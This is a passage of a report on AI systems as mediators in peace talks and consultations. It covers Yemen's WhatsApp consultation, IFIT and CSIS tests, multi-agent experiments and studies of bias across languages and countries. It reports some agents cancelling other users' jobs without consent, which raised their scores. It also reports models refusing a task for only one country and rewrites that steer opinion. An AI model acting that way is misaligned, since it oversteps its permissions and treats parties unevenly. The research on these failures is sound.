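77% of the participants viewed the vision favourably, though many said their support depended on how it would be carried out. Another 8.7% were mainly negative, mostly over whether the south should become independent. Jobs and the economy were the most common concerns. Participants also made detailed proposals for merging the armed forces and guaranteeing women's representation.

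The analysis also found three claims on which opinion split almost evenly:

- whether national reconciliation is still possible while the country is divided, or must wait for a political settlement
- whether international involvement helps Yemen recover or keeps the conflict going
- whether to build democratic institutions first or restore stability and public services first

Kufus considers these splits the most significant finding, and they are more useful to a mediator than the 77%. Any agreement would have to resolve the three questions or work despite the disagreement. However, the percentages come from an analysis of free-text answers rather than votes on the three claims, so a small difference between the two halves would mean nothing.

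The way CMI recruited participants also weakens the approval figure. Its contacts in the political parties nominated young members, so the parties whose leaders had helped to write the vision were choosing the people who would judge it. Kufus acknowledges that this probably favoured well-connected young people over grassroots activists, and that the need for digital skills and an internet connection favoured urban, educated ones. However, endorsement by party leaders also helped people to trust an unfamiliar chatbot.

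#### An error over a disputed word

CMI staff checked the software's topics against the original answers and found most of the topics accurate. But the software sometimes had trouble with closely related political terms, such as "federalism" and "decentralisation", which participants used in different ways. Under federalism, a constitution guarantees the regions certain powers, whereas a decentralised government may be able to take back the powers it gives them.

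This would be a minor slip in most surveys, but it matters more in Yemen, where a national dialogue in 2013 and 2014 collapsed amid disputes over federalism and power-sharing. The vision itself calls for a federal state. A party that wants guaranteed regional powers could read a mislabelled summary as support for much less, or the reverse. Staff were able to correct these errors by hand because they knew the politics and had the original answers. They also restored meaning that some Yemeni political concepts had lost in the English translation.

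#### Privacy, and what the parties did with the results

CMI did not collect names. It stored the data on servers in Europe and limited access to a few staff. WhatsApp encrypts messages in transit, but CMI's system needed access to their contents to transcribe and translate them. The database held the original voice recordings, and the chatbot also asked each person's age, gender, location and party. The participants were known party activists from seven political groupings, with an average of only about nine per governorate, so anyone who obtained the full records might well recognise a particular person even without names. There is no sign that this happened.

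CMI sent the final report to the participants and to the party representatives working on the vision. It intended the findings to inform the policy roadmaps that the parties would write next. Kufus does not identify any change in a party's position or in the text of the vision. But the consultation reached political decision-makers more directly than most, because the party representatives who received the report had written the vision and were still working on it.

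CMI has since used WhatsApp consultations in Guinea-Bissau, Sudan and the South Caucasus, according to its *"Digital peacemaking" terminology* (2026). In the South Caucasus, CMI gathered views from Armenians and Azerbaijanis before they met in person.

### Why results so seldom reach the negotiators

Smaller projects suggest some reasons why so little happens after a consultation. In *Deliberative Technologies in Youth, Peace & Security*, Slachmuijlder (2026) reviews 18 months of trials supported by the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground and calls the problem the "uptake gap". The organisers were often enthusiastic about the tools and could collect opinions quickly, but then lacked the time or money to interpret the results and report back. Some hesitated to cite the findings in official meetings because they could not show whom the participants represented.

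Their hesitation was sometimes justified. One consultation used Polis to prepare recommendations for the US government on preventing violent extremism. Its organisers sent the link to 113 young people, who produced 61 statements and 857 votes, about 14 per statement. That is enough to suggest ideas, but an official would be right to doubt claims about what "young people" in dozens of countries think. Slachmuijlder recommends adding a short note to each set of results that explains how the organisers found participants and what the method cannot show.

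Access was a more basic obstacle, as these tools often work worst where people are most cut off from peace talks. A planned Polis consultation in South Sudan failed because the young leaders had no internet connection, and the team switched to a text-message survey. In many parts of Syria, participants could reach Remesh only through a VPN, software that hides a user's location, and this sometimes seemed to make the translations less accurate.

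The results were more hopeful in Nigeria, where a coalition reviewing the country's action plan on youth and peace used WhatsApp to collect voice messages from regions that meetings in the capital tend to miss. People raised police abuse, exclusion from education and ethnic tension, and their views sometimes contradicted what established youth networks had assumed. The coalition's members welcomed this and reconsidered some of their own positions. However, they were not negotiating with an enemy, and they had asked for the information because they wanted to use it.

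In another of Slachmuijlder's cases, 51 young Africans and Europeans described their experience as "participation without power". Sweden Abroad (2025) reports that youth participants at a 2025 forum in Stockholm complained that digital consultations often have no connection to decisions. CMI warns that people who take part from a distance do not see the compromises negotiators have to make, and may reject the outcome for that reason. A consultation that does not affect decisions could therefore leave people more distrustful of a peace process than if nobody had consulted them.

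Better information can also make negotiations harder. Hirblinger, Brummer and Kufus (2023), in *Leveraging digital methods in the quest for peaceful futures*, studied two unofficial dialogues that CMI had run in Yemen and Libya with other digital tools. All three had worked for or with CMI. They point out that data has a "scientific" appeal, which leads people to expect more objective decisions. But the sides in a war often disagree about values and what happened to them, and figures that one side treats as neutral may remind the other of a grievance. In such cases more evidence can produce a deadlock. A mediator who learns that young Yemenis are evenly divided over reconciliation knows what they disagree about, but each party can still cite the half that agrees with it.

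## What changes when the parties are governments

Researchers have tested AI mediators with citizens, students and peacebuilders, but apparently not yet with two governments. Whether the results carry over depends on how the settings differ. Government delegates differ from citizens in several ways, and each difference creates a problem for a particular part of an AI mediator.

### How a delegate differs from a citizen

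A citizen in the Habermas Machine trials spoke for herself and could change her mind on the spot, but a delegate works from instructions. Her ministry tells her which wording to seek, which to accept as a fallback and which to refuse, and she has to refer anything else to her capital. She may have to reject a compromise she thinks is excellent. This difference mainly affects the reward model, because a delegate's opening statement is her government's public position and her reaction to a draft depends on instructions the model does not have.

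Instructions slow down the critique round too. The British participants reacted to a draft within minutes, whereas a ministry may need days to consult its lawyers, the army and the treasury. The shift in opinion that DeepMind's team measured also has no obvious equivalent among governments. A delegate persuaded by a good draft must still persuade her government before its position changes. Delegates sometimes manage this, but to detect it an experiment would have to track how officials in the capital respond to the draft.

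Negotiators also hide how far they would go, because an opponent who knows their limit will push them to it. Suppose two states are discussing how quickly one of them must withdraw its troops. The first demands 3 months but would accept up to 12. The second asks for 24 months but could manage it in 8. Any period from 8 to 12 months would suit both. If a model has only their statements and splits the difference, it will propose 13.5 months, which the first state will refuse. The model cannot find the overlap, however well it writes, because neither state has disclosed its limit.

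Private meetings exist partly to solve this problem. In the dispute over the basketball jersey, the researchers told the mediators what each side cared about most. An AI mediating between governments would have only the information they chose to reveal, which would probably fall somewhere between their public positions and their real priorities.

How much governments tell the system depends on secrecy. Citizens could write frankly because they were anonymous, but a government in two-party talks cannot be, so it needs confidence that its words will not leak. At Camp David in 1978, the Americans kept reporters away from the Egyptian and Israeli delegations for this reason. If a delegation types its real limit into a commercial model, it may also reveal that limit to the company that runs the model, and possibly to that company's government. The parties may therefore need to negotiate who hosts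 the system.

Diplomats sometimes choose a phrase because people can read it in two ways. After the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, UN Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Without "the" before "territories", the English could mean all of the territories or only some, while the French version, "des territoires occupés", is easier to read as all of them. The council adopted the resolution unanimously, and people have argued about the wording ever since.

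Deliberate ambiguity is a problem for the writing model and for any translation step. The Habermas Machine's statements are clear, which is normally a virtue, but a model that clarified "territories" as "all the territories" or "some territories" would have wrecked the compromise of 1967. The bland drafts that AI mediators tend to produce would not work either, because they are vague throughout, whereas a good diplomatic text is precise except at the few points that the parties have chosen to leave open. The United Nations mediation guidance asks for agreements to be as precise as possible, to leave fewer disputes for later. Somebody would have to tell the model which phrases to keep ambiguous in every language of the text.

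In many international bodies, a single member can stop a decision, so Remesh's max-min rule suits them better than the Habermas Machine's majority ranking. However, consensus at the UN usually means that nobody formally objects, and a government may let a text pass even if it dislikes it. A reward model would therefore need to learn what makes a delegation object, rather than what people like.

Under consensus, a draft also becomes more likely to fail as more governments take part. If each government independently has a 98% chance of letting a draft pass, the draft has a 96% chance of passing with two governments, 58% with 27 (the number in the European Union) and only 2% with the UN's 193 members. The odds are better in practice because governments often follow their allies, but a system could still predict almost every government's position correctly and miss the one that blocks the text.

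Finally, delegates have to win support for the result at home. In 2016 the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas signed a peace agreement after four years of talks, but voters rejected it by 50.2% to 49.8%. The two sides revised the agreement, and Congress approved the new version. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of bargaining as a two-level game, in which negotiators deal with the other side abroad and with legislators, parties and interest groups at home.

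A ratification vote among the delegates settles less than a vote among citizens does. An AI mediator could also estimate how each country's public would react to a draft, and the experiments with citizens are directly relevant to that task. But negotiators have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, because "my parliament will never accept this" is a good excuse for not conceding. When a negotiator makes this claim to the model in private, the model has few ways to check it.

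### The single negotiating text

The diplomatic procedure that most resembles an AI mediator is the single negotiating text, which the Harvard negotiation scholar Roger Fisher promoted. In ordinary bargaining, each side defends its own draft. With a single text, a mediator listens to both sides, writes one draft that neither has to defend, and asks each what is wrong with it. The mediator then revises the draft and asks again. Neither side has to accept anything until the mediator can no longer improve the text and asks both for a yes or a no.

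President Jimmy Carter used this procedure at Camp David with Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. The two leaders' first meetings went so badly that Carter mostly kept them apart and negotiated with each side separately. The American team wrote about 23 drafts in 13 days. The talks produced two framework agreements, one of which led to the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel in March 1979.

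The Habermas Machine follows a similar cycle, but its participants choose among rival statements, whereas Carter's team kept one text and changed the parts that drew objections. Governments would probably find Carter's method easier, because their lawyers could concentrate on what had changed since the last draft instead of having to review sixteen new versions of a treaty.

A model could do several jobs within the procedure:

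- sort the objections to a draft by clause, and mark the ones that conflict
- suggest alternative wordings for a disputed sentence
- check whether a change to one article contradicts another
- keep a log that links every change to the objection behind it

The mediator would still have to decide which objections are serious, which wordings to show to whom, and when to stop. Faster drafting alone would not help much, because Carter's team was already producing nearly two drafts a day and leaders need time to think about what they are giving up.

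Help with sorting would be most valuable in talks with many parties. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, committee chairs produced a single negotiating text in 1975 for about 150 states, and the conference took until 1982 to turn it into a convention. Even then it had to hold a vote, with 130 states in favour and four against. The United States was one of the four, and objected to the rules on mining the deep seabed. A model could have saved the chairs a great deal of reading, but it could not have resolved the American objection through better wording, because the conflict was over interests.

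A draft also gets some of its force from the person who presents it. Sadat and Begin could not reject Carter's text without disappointing a president whose support they both needed. A government risks no such relationship by rejecting a paragraph written by a machine. This may help early on, when a mediator wants blunt criticism and nobody has to worry about offending the author, but it is a handicap at the end, when the mediator needs the parties to agree.

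### What mediators bring besides a text

Carter brought American leverage to Camp David as well as a draft. When Sadat prepared to leave, Carter warned him that walking out would damage Egypt's relations with the United States. The United States later helped build two air bases in Israel's Negev desert to replace those Israel gave up in Sinai, and it gave both countries large amounts of aid. A language model lacks this kind of leverage because it has nothing to give or withhold.

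A state that withdraws its troops needs to know that somebody will act if the other side cheats. *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviews the research on how wars end and reports that outside monitoring, verification and security guarantees help agreements last. A government or an international organisation still has to send the monitors, even if an AI model drafts the monitoring clause.

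#### Why a biased mediator may be easier to believe

Mediators also pass on information, and the parties have to decide whether to trust it. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a biased mediator can be more believable than a neutral one. Wars can start because one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing. A mediator who knows better can warn that side that its opponent will fight and advise it to give way. But a mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to give this warning even when it is false, because it makes a concession more likely. The listener knows this and discounts the warning.

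In a simplified example, country A can concede, which gives it 40 points, or hold firm against country B. If A holds firm, it gets 60 points if B backs down and 20 if B fights. The mediator has found out whether B is 90% or 10% likely to fight.

| Chance that B fights | A's result if it concedes | A's average result if it holds firm | Advice from a mediator who only wants peace | Advice from A's ally |
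|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 24 | Concede | Concede |
| 10% | 40 | 56 | Concede | Hold firm |

The mediator who only wants peace gives A the same advice whether or not B will fight, so A learns nothing from it. The ally's advice depends on whether B will fight, so if the ally tells A to concede, A has good reason to believe that B will.

On this argument, a language model with no stake in the dispute has a credibility problem. The problem is worse if its developers trained it to win endorsement, because it then tends to favour whatever the parties will accept, as the peace-at-any-price mediator does. A model also has little information about B's resolve beyond what B has told it, whereas a mediating state may have intelligence reports and old contacts.

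One possible advantage of software over a human envoy is that both sides could read its instructions and test it on invented cases before the talks. If they could confirm that it always reported the 90% and the 10% accurately, A could believe it even if it were not an ally. But current testing methods cannot make a government that certain about how a model will behave in a new situation.

Kydd's argument applies only to warnings that a mediator gives the side it favours. It does not show that bias is useful in general, since the other side has no reason to trust its opponent's ally.

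#### Consent and impartiality in the UN guidance

Under the United Nations mediation guidance, by contrast, impartiality is essential because a process that seems biased can undermine progress, and mediators who can no longer keep a balanced approach should hand over to someone else. The two views can be reconciled, because an envoy can run a balanced process while asking a friendly government to give one side the bad news.

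It is less clear how an AI mediator would meet the standard of impartiality. A human envoy may notice that she has begun to favour one side and step down. With an AI mediator, the people running the model would have to detect the slant, then decide whether changing the model during the talks was fair to both parties.

The guidance also lists confidentiality and security among the factors that help a mediator win the parties' consent. Parties who accept an envoy have not necessarily agreed to her use of a language model, so she would have to ask them separately. Withdrawing consent is also harder with software. When one side ends the mediation, a human envoy leaves with her memories and notes, but an AI system may still hold every word that side told it in private.

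### How well models do as peace advisers

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on negotiations and political transitions, has tested whether models follow basic good practice in conflict resolution. In *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) asked six models for advice on situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two five-person teams judged the answers on ten criteria, such as whether the model checked the context and the user's goals and whether it warned of risks.

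According to IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* dataset (2025), the 18 answers came from free versions of the models and were scored on each criterion: ten points for a "strong yes", five for a "yes", zero for a "no" and minus five for a "strong no". A model that got a "yes" on every criterion would score 50, the pass mark. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) repeated the test with the same three scenarios.

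| Model | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

No model passed in either year. With only three answers per model, the ranking means little, and Gemini's fall from first place to fifth may partly reflect chance. The general failure is more informative. In 2025 the models asked almost no questions before giving advice, averaging 0.18 out of ten for checking the context and 0.06 for checking what the user wanted to achieve. A mediator normally does both before suggesting anything.

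A paragraph of instructions corrected much of this. In August 2025, IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* described a retest on two of the three scenarios, in which the researchers first told the models to follow basic conflict resolution practice. The average rose by 17.3 points, with ChatGPT reaching 59.7 and DeepSeek 50.3, both above the pass mark. Average scores rose to 4.65 for checking the context and 2.82 for checking goals. The instructions raised the overall average more than the following year of development did, although the two comparisons do not cover exactly the same scenarios.

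Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the researchers took the instructions from their scoring criteria. Still, it suggests that the models could follow good practice but did not do so by default. Anyone who builds an AI mediator will write instructions for it, so the default scores probably understate what a careful builder could achieve.

But passing the test would not qualify a model to mediate. IFIT scored whether answers followed professional practice, and nobody can say whether the advice would have worked in Sudan. Each model also advised only one person, so the test did not show how it would treat two parties who were both watching for favouritism.

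#### A model drafts peace terms for Ukraine

In early 2025, as the United States and Russia were opening talks in Saudi Arabia, the CSIS researchers went further and had a model draft peace agreements. They supplied the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks on Ukraine. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and the model writes its answer from them. They first asked the model about past agreements, then about the main issues in Ukraine and the likely obstacles, and finally asked it for three versions of a deal.

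The model identified the issues specialists would expect, including territory, security guarantees, Ukraine's relationship with NATO and hardline factions at home. Its drafts were much less convincing. The "minimalist" one called for a ceasefire and Russian withdrawal from Ukraine, with no monitoring or security guarantees. It had few clauses, but Russia would have to give up the territory it held for little beyond an end to the fighting, and Ukraine would have no protection if the Russian army came back.

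The most comprehensive draft contained a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, which CSIS calls problematic from a Ukrainian and Western point of view. The source documents may partly explain why the pact was included. Most peace agreements since 1989 ended civil wars, after which former enemies had to share a state and often merged their armies. A model working from such texts could easily propose joint security for two countries where it makes no sense.

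When the researchers asked for a deal closer to Ukraine's interests, the model produced a contradictory one that dropped the pact and let Ukraine join NATO later, but also committed Ukraine to remaining non-aligned. The researchers had to adjust their instructions to get consistent terms on territory, and the model's output included little about how monitoring and verification would work. Current models would probably make fewer logical mistakes, but they would still lack information about what Moscow or Kyiv would secretly accept, which no archive of old agreements contains.

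Models may also favour some countries over others. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this tendency.

### What small delegations gain and lose

A large country can send a specialist to every session of a conference, while a small one may have two or three people to cover a dozen meetings, some of them at the same time. A model that translates, summarises the latest drafts and finds out how earlier treaties dealt with the same problem would help the small delegation most, because it has nobody else to do the work. If a mediator collects views in writing, a small state can also submit its views alongside a superpower's without having to catch anyone's attention in a corridor.

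But the large delegation can use the same tools to produce more amendments and longer submissions, which the small one then has to deal with. The tools will also differ in quality. The US State Department runs its own internal platform, while a poor country's mission may depend on free chatbots of the kind that IFIT tested. The mission would then be sending its negotiating notes to a foreign company and getting mediocre advice in return.

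Small states get much of their influence from acting together. The Alliance of Small Island States, for example, speaks for dozens of countries in climate talks. An AI mediator that collected views from each delegation separately could weaken such a group, unless it accepted joint submissions and let allies consult before ranking any drafts. Under a consensus rule, even the smallest member can block a text. A small state that let a majority formula choose the draft would give up some of its strongest protection for convenience.

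### When each side has its own AI

Governments can use AI privately without agreeing on anything, so private use is likely to spread first. On 27 November 2026 the Russian state news agency Prime reported Kirill Dmitriev's remarks about using AI to prepare for international negotiations. He said one could ask a model to strengthen the Russian position, and could also load data into it and ask what an agreement would look like. He thought Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but added that people must always check the output and that their role remains crucial.

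Prime's report does not mention Ukraine. The claim that he was talking about the Ukraine peace drafts comes from Ukrainian media such as 24 Kanal, so it is less certain than their headlines suggest. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, he did not name the AI system he uses.

The CSIS researchers did much the same for the other side when they asked their model for a draft closer to Ukraine's interests. A model will produce such drafts for anyone, as often as they ask. If both governments revise their own drafts this way, each revision may move the two texts further apart, which is the habit Fisher wanted the single negotiating text to break. These tools would do more good if each delegation used them on the mediator's draft, to work out what they would give up by accepting a clause and what to ask for in return.

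#### Agents that speak for their users

A government could go further and let a model take part in the talks on its behalf. Habermolt, a platform whose agents deliberate for their users, suggests one difficulty, which is that the agents' opinions tend to be alike. Low and colleagues found just as much similarity among agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.745 for the platform's own agents and 0.747 for the outside agents, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview. So states that chose different suppliers might still end up with agents that expressed much the same generic position.

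Corrections are a bigger problem in diplomacy than on Habermolt. When a Habermolt user edits an opinion, the platform cannot tell whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind. Between governments, the other side would react very differently to an agent making an unauthorised statement than to a government going back on an offer. A correction on Habermolt also leaves the agent's contributions to earlier discussions unchanged. A foreign ministry would have to find and retract every one, after the other side had already read them.

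Delegating to AI agents also removes people from the discussion. Low and colleagues point out that on Habermolt the agents do most of the deliberating that might have changed their users' minds. Two delegations that let agents negotiate for them may agree on a text sooner, but they will not know each other any better when problems with it arise.

#### Separate agents or one shared agent

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether a group does better when one agent serves everyone or when each user has their own. They ran five models through 77 scenarios in which users compete for something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's appointments or a shared booking. Sensible compromises were available in these scenarios.

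The shared agent generally did better. In the computing task, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result when it acted as a single agent for everyone. With one agent per user, it achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they could not. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32%, 12% and 2% in the same three setups. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

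In the clinic, where all the agents could read shared notes about the patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5% of cases when they could message each other and 81% when they could not. This slightly favours using a shared document like the single negotiating text, though booking appointments is very different from diplomacy.

In the booking task, one user made a specific request, such as paying a larger share so that others would pay less. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that made the final booking, but that agent received it in time in only about half to two-thirds of cases. The researchers reran failed attempts with and without a rule that no agent could complete a booking until it had read all its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% without it. Governments that let agents exchange proposals would need at least this safeguard, and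 would be wise to let only people make commitments on their behalf.

These results do not show that two governments should share an agent. The shared agent did well partly because it saw everybody's requests, and governments hide theirs. The researchers also scored most tasks by the total benefit to the group. A state will not accept a loss just because the total rose, and unlike the users in these scenarios, it can leave the negotiation.

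Another arrangement in the computing task more closely resembles two delegations with their own advisers and a mediator between them. Each user kept a separate agent, and the researchers added a team lead, which had no jobs of its own, to direct or advise the others. Claude teams with a lead did better than those without one at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single shared agent. Unlike a mediator between delegations, though, the lead had a clear objective to maximise.

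The same task also shows why a high total can mislead. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Between governments, taking something from the other side without its consent would probably end the talks, even if it greatly improved the total.

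## How a mediator can tilt an outcome without anyone intending it

An AI mediator can shift an outcome towards one side without anyone intending it and without leaving a record of having done so. This is steering, a shift in what a group decides that comes from the mediator or facilitator rather than from the members' own arguments. Leanings from the model's training are enough to cause it, as is an instruction whose effects nobody checked.

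Suppose two countries disagree about a dam on a shared river, and each sends an AI mediator a paper in its own language. The model translates both papers and might turn a demand into a request. It then summarises them and has to leave something out. It reads one paper before the other, which can affect how it weighs them. When it drafts a text, it has to call last summer's events either "reduced flow" or "a water cut-off", and it has to start from somebody's figure for the minimum release. Throughout, it follows standing instructions that somebody may have written for a different purpose. A delegate who checked any one of these steps might find nothing to object to, but several small shifts in the same direction could leave her country with much less water.

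### The language a party writes in

For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to rate their agreement with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Each pair had one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement. On Crimea, for example, one statement based a claim on Russia's historical ties and the other on Ukraine's recognised borders. Chupilkin then calculated a balance, on a scale from −100 to 100, by subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones.

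| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language. That alone doesn't prove bias, because one side of a pair may be better founded than the other, so an unbiased model wouldn't necessarily score zero. The gap of 25.5 points between the scores in Ukrainian and Russian is stronger evidence of bias, since the statements were the same apart from any changes in translation. The low score in Sango is harder to interpret, because a model that handles a language badly may give ratings near the middle of the scale, which would look like a shift towards Russia.

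Among 41 donor countries, those whose official languages drew more Russia-leaning answers had also given Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but did not trace any there.

A model may show different biases when it reads Kyiv's paper in Ukrainian and Moscow's in Russian. Translating both into English first at least subjects them to the same biases, but it adds translation errors. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' project also found that native speakers preferred statements from a model instructed in their own language.

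Users also can't predict how a change of language will affect a model's advice. In *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), Llama 4 gave cooperative strategic advice in English and could become much more coercive in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could become more cooperative in Turkish. Some models hardly change. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put the same yes-or-no votes to models in four Swiss languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral on only 50%. Mistral answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it also refused 42% of the Romansh questions. If those refusals counted as no, the Romansh figure would fall to about 48%. Testing one model in English is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in talks held in Turkish, or of how another model will behave.

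### How models treat rival countries

Researchers can look for favouritism by keeping a situation fixed and changing only the country names. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a study for CSIS and the company Scale AI, did this with 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, agreements and alliances, swapping the countries to produce 66,473 questions. The seven models tested, all now old, often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

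It isn't obvious whom this favours, because advice to hold back could save a government from a war or weaken its bargaining position. But if two delegations used such a model as a private adviser, it might recommend a firmer stance to the American delegation than to the Russian one in the same position. Jensen and colleagues stress that their scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark can show that a model treats countries differently but not which treatment is wrong.

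*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) criticises that benchmark for using invented situations and having no reference point, and uses UN Security Council records instead. In the most useful of its five tests, a model played each permanent member and voted on 66 draft resolutions that the council had not adopted. The model scored +1 each time it voted for a text that the country had actually opposed, −1 for the reverse, and half a point when only one of them abstained. A total of zero means that the errors cancelled out.

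| Country played | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |

All four models portrayed the three Western members as more agreeable than they had been. Only GPT-4o-mini portrayed China and Russia as far more obstructive than their records show. These errors matter for mediation because the reward model in the Habermas Machine predicts how a party will vote on a draft. A mediator that overestimated Western agreement would predict that the United States would accept texts it would in fact veto.

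Choi and colleagues conclude from all five tests that the models lean against China and Russia and towards the United States, Britain and France. The other tests are weaker evidence for this. In one, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the model that a veto had blocked them, and asked who had cast it. Mistral named Russia for 584 of about 654 resolutions, and the researchers count every such answer as bias. But Russia has cast more vetoes than any other country, so it is a sensible guess. GPT-4o-mini named the United States more often than Russia (394 times to 240). In another test, the headlines that models wrote about failed resolutions were only very slightly more favourable to France than to Russia. All four models are also small or dated.

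*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on invented violations of international law set in the future. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in which country attacked the other. The model had to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the two sides. Another language model then scored how unevenly the two answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

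All seven open-weight models were less even-handed about rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States, than about fictional countries or pairs with calm relations, such as France and Germany. The average gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5 122B. Part of any score is ordinary inconsistency, because rewording the opening sentence of a prompt also produced quite uneven answers. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the unevenness caused by rewording.

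The models' treatment of rival countries differed mostly in loaded wording and in who got the blame, which are easy to miss in a draft. Some models also refused the task, or dismissed the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. In a mediation this could do more damage than loaded wording, because the model would set out one government's case but not the other's.

The order of inputs is easier to correct for. A model that compares two texts may favour one because of the order in which they appear, so Abboud and colleagues had their judge read every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. Choi and colleagues also swapped or shuffled the countries in their questions. A mediator that reads the submissions only once, in the order they arrived, lacks this protection.

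### Small changes in wording

A model can change a text's meaning even when instructed to preserve it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short human-written texts on 13 disputed topics, including gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. They asked the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning.

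Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), based on how closely it resembled texts that people had labelled. The main analysis left out any rewrite that had switched sides, on the grounds that the writer would notice and reject it. Among the remaining rewrites, Gemma 3 12B still pushed posts towards "in favour" on every topic in that set except atheism, where it pushed them towards "against". Models from the other families showed broadly similar patterns.

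Asking a model for its own opinion helps only a little in checking it as a mediator. The correlation between models' stated opinions and the slant they added was 0.41, and on atheism their answers were favourable but their edits slanted posts against it. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring software can make mistakes and that human readers should check the results. Social media posts are also much looser than treaty language, and a delegation's lawyers would check an edit more closely than someone posting online. But the lawyers' draft would blend several parties' words, so they would have no single original to compare it against.

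### How a small lean can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues also adapted a standard model of how opinions spread to work out what could happen if many people communicate through the same slanted AI model. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, a person's new opinion is a mix of their starting opinion, with weight λ, and the average opinion their contacts seem to hold, with weight 1 − λ. A person with a high λ is stubborn.

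The AI changes what the contacts seem to hold. In the simplest version, someone with opinion x appears to hold

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν.

Here ν is the opinion the AI pulls towards, and 1 − m is how hard it pulls. The effect is the same as giving everybody one more contact, an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion is always ν.

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion is

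long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

The one-off shift is how far the AI moves the average opinion from its starting point when people don't influence each other. If the average starts at 0.50 and the AI pulls towards 0.80 with m = 0.9, the shift is (1 − 0.9) × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.03.

| Weight on own starting opinion (λ) | Multiplier | Average opinion in the long run |
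|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.519 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.557 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.642 |

The shift an AI causes in people's opinions shrinks if they are stubborn and grows if they follow their contacts, because the AI then edits opinions it has already shifted. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom used the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

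These are calculations, and the researchers did not observe anyone's opinion changing. The formula also gives some reason to worry less about negotiating rooms, because there are few delegates and their instructions from their capitals make them very hard to sway. Growth is more likely in a long public consultation whose participants keep reading AI-edited versions of one another's views, or in a foreign ministry whose staff all polish their reports with the same model.

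### One line in the instructions

An operator can also bias a mediator through the standing instructions it gives the model, possibly without realising it. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the company's language model, Grok, to add context to users' posts. X has published the feature's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could rebuild it. They ran their version five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half supporting abortion rights and half opposing them. Each run returned three claims, and another language model classified all 1,170.

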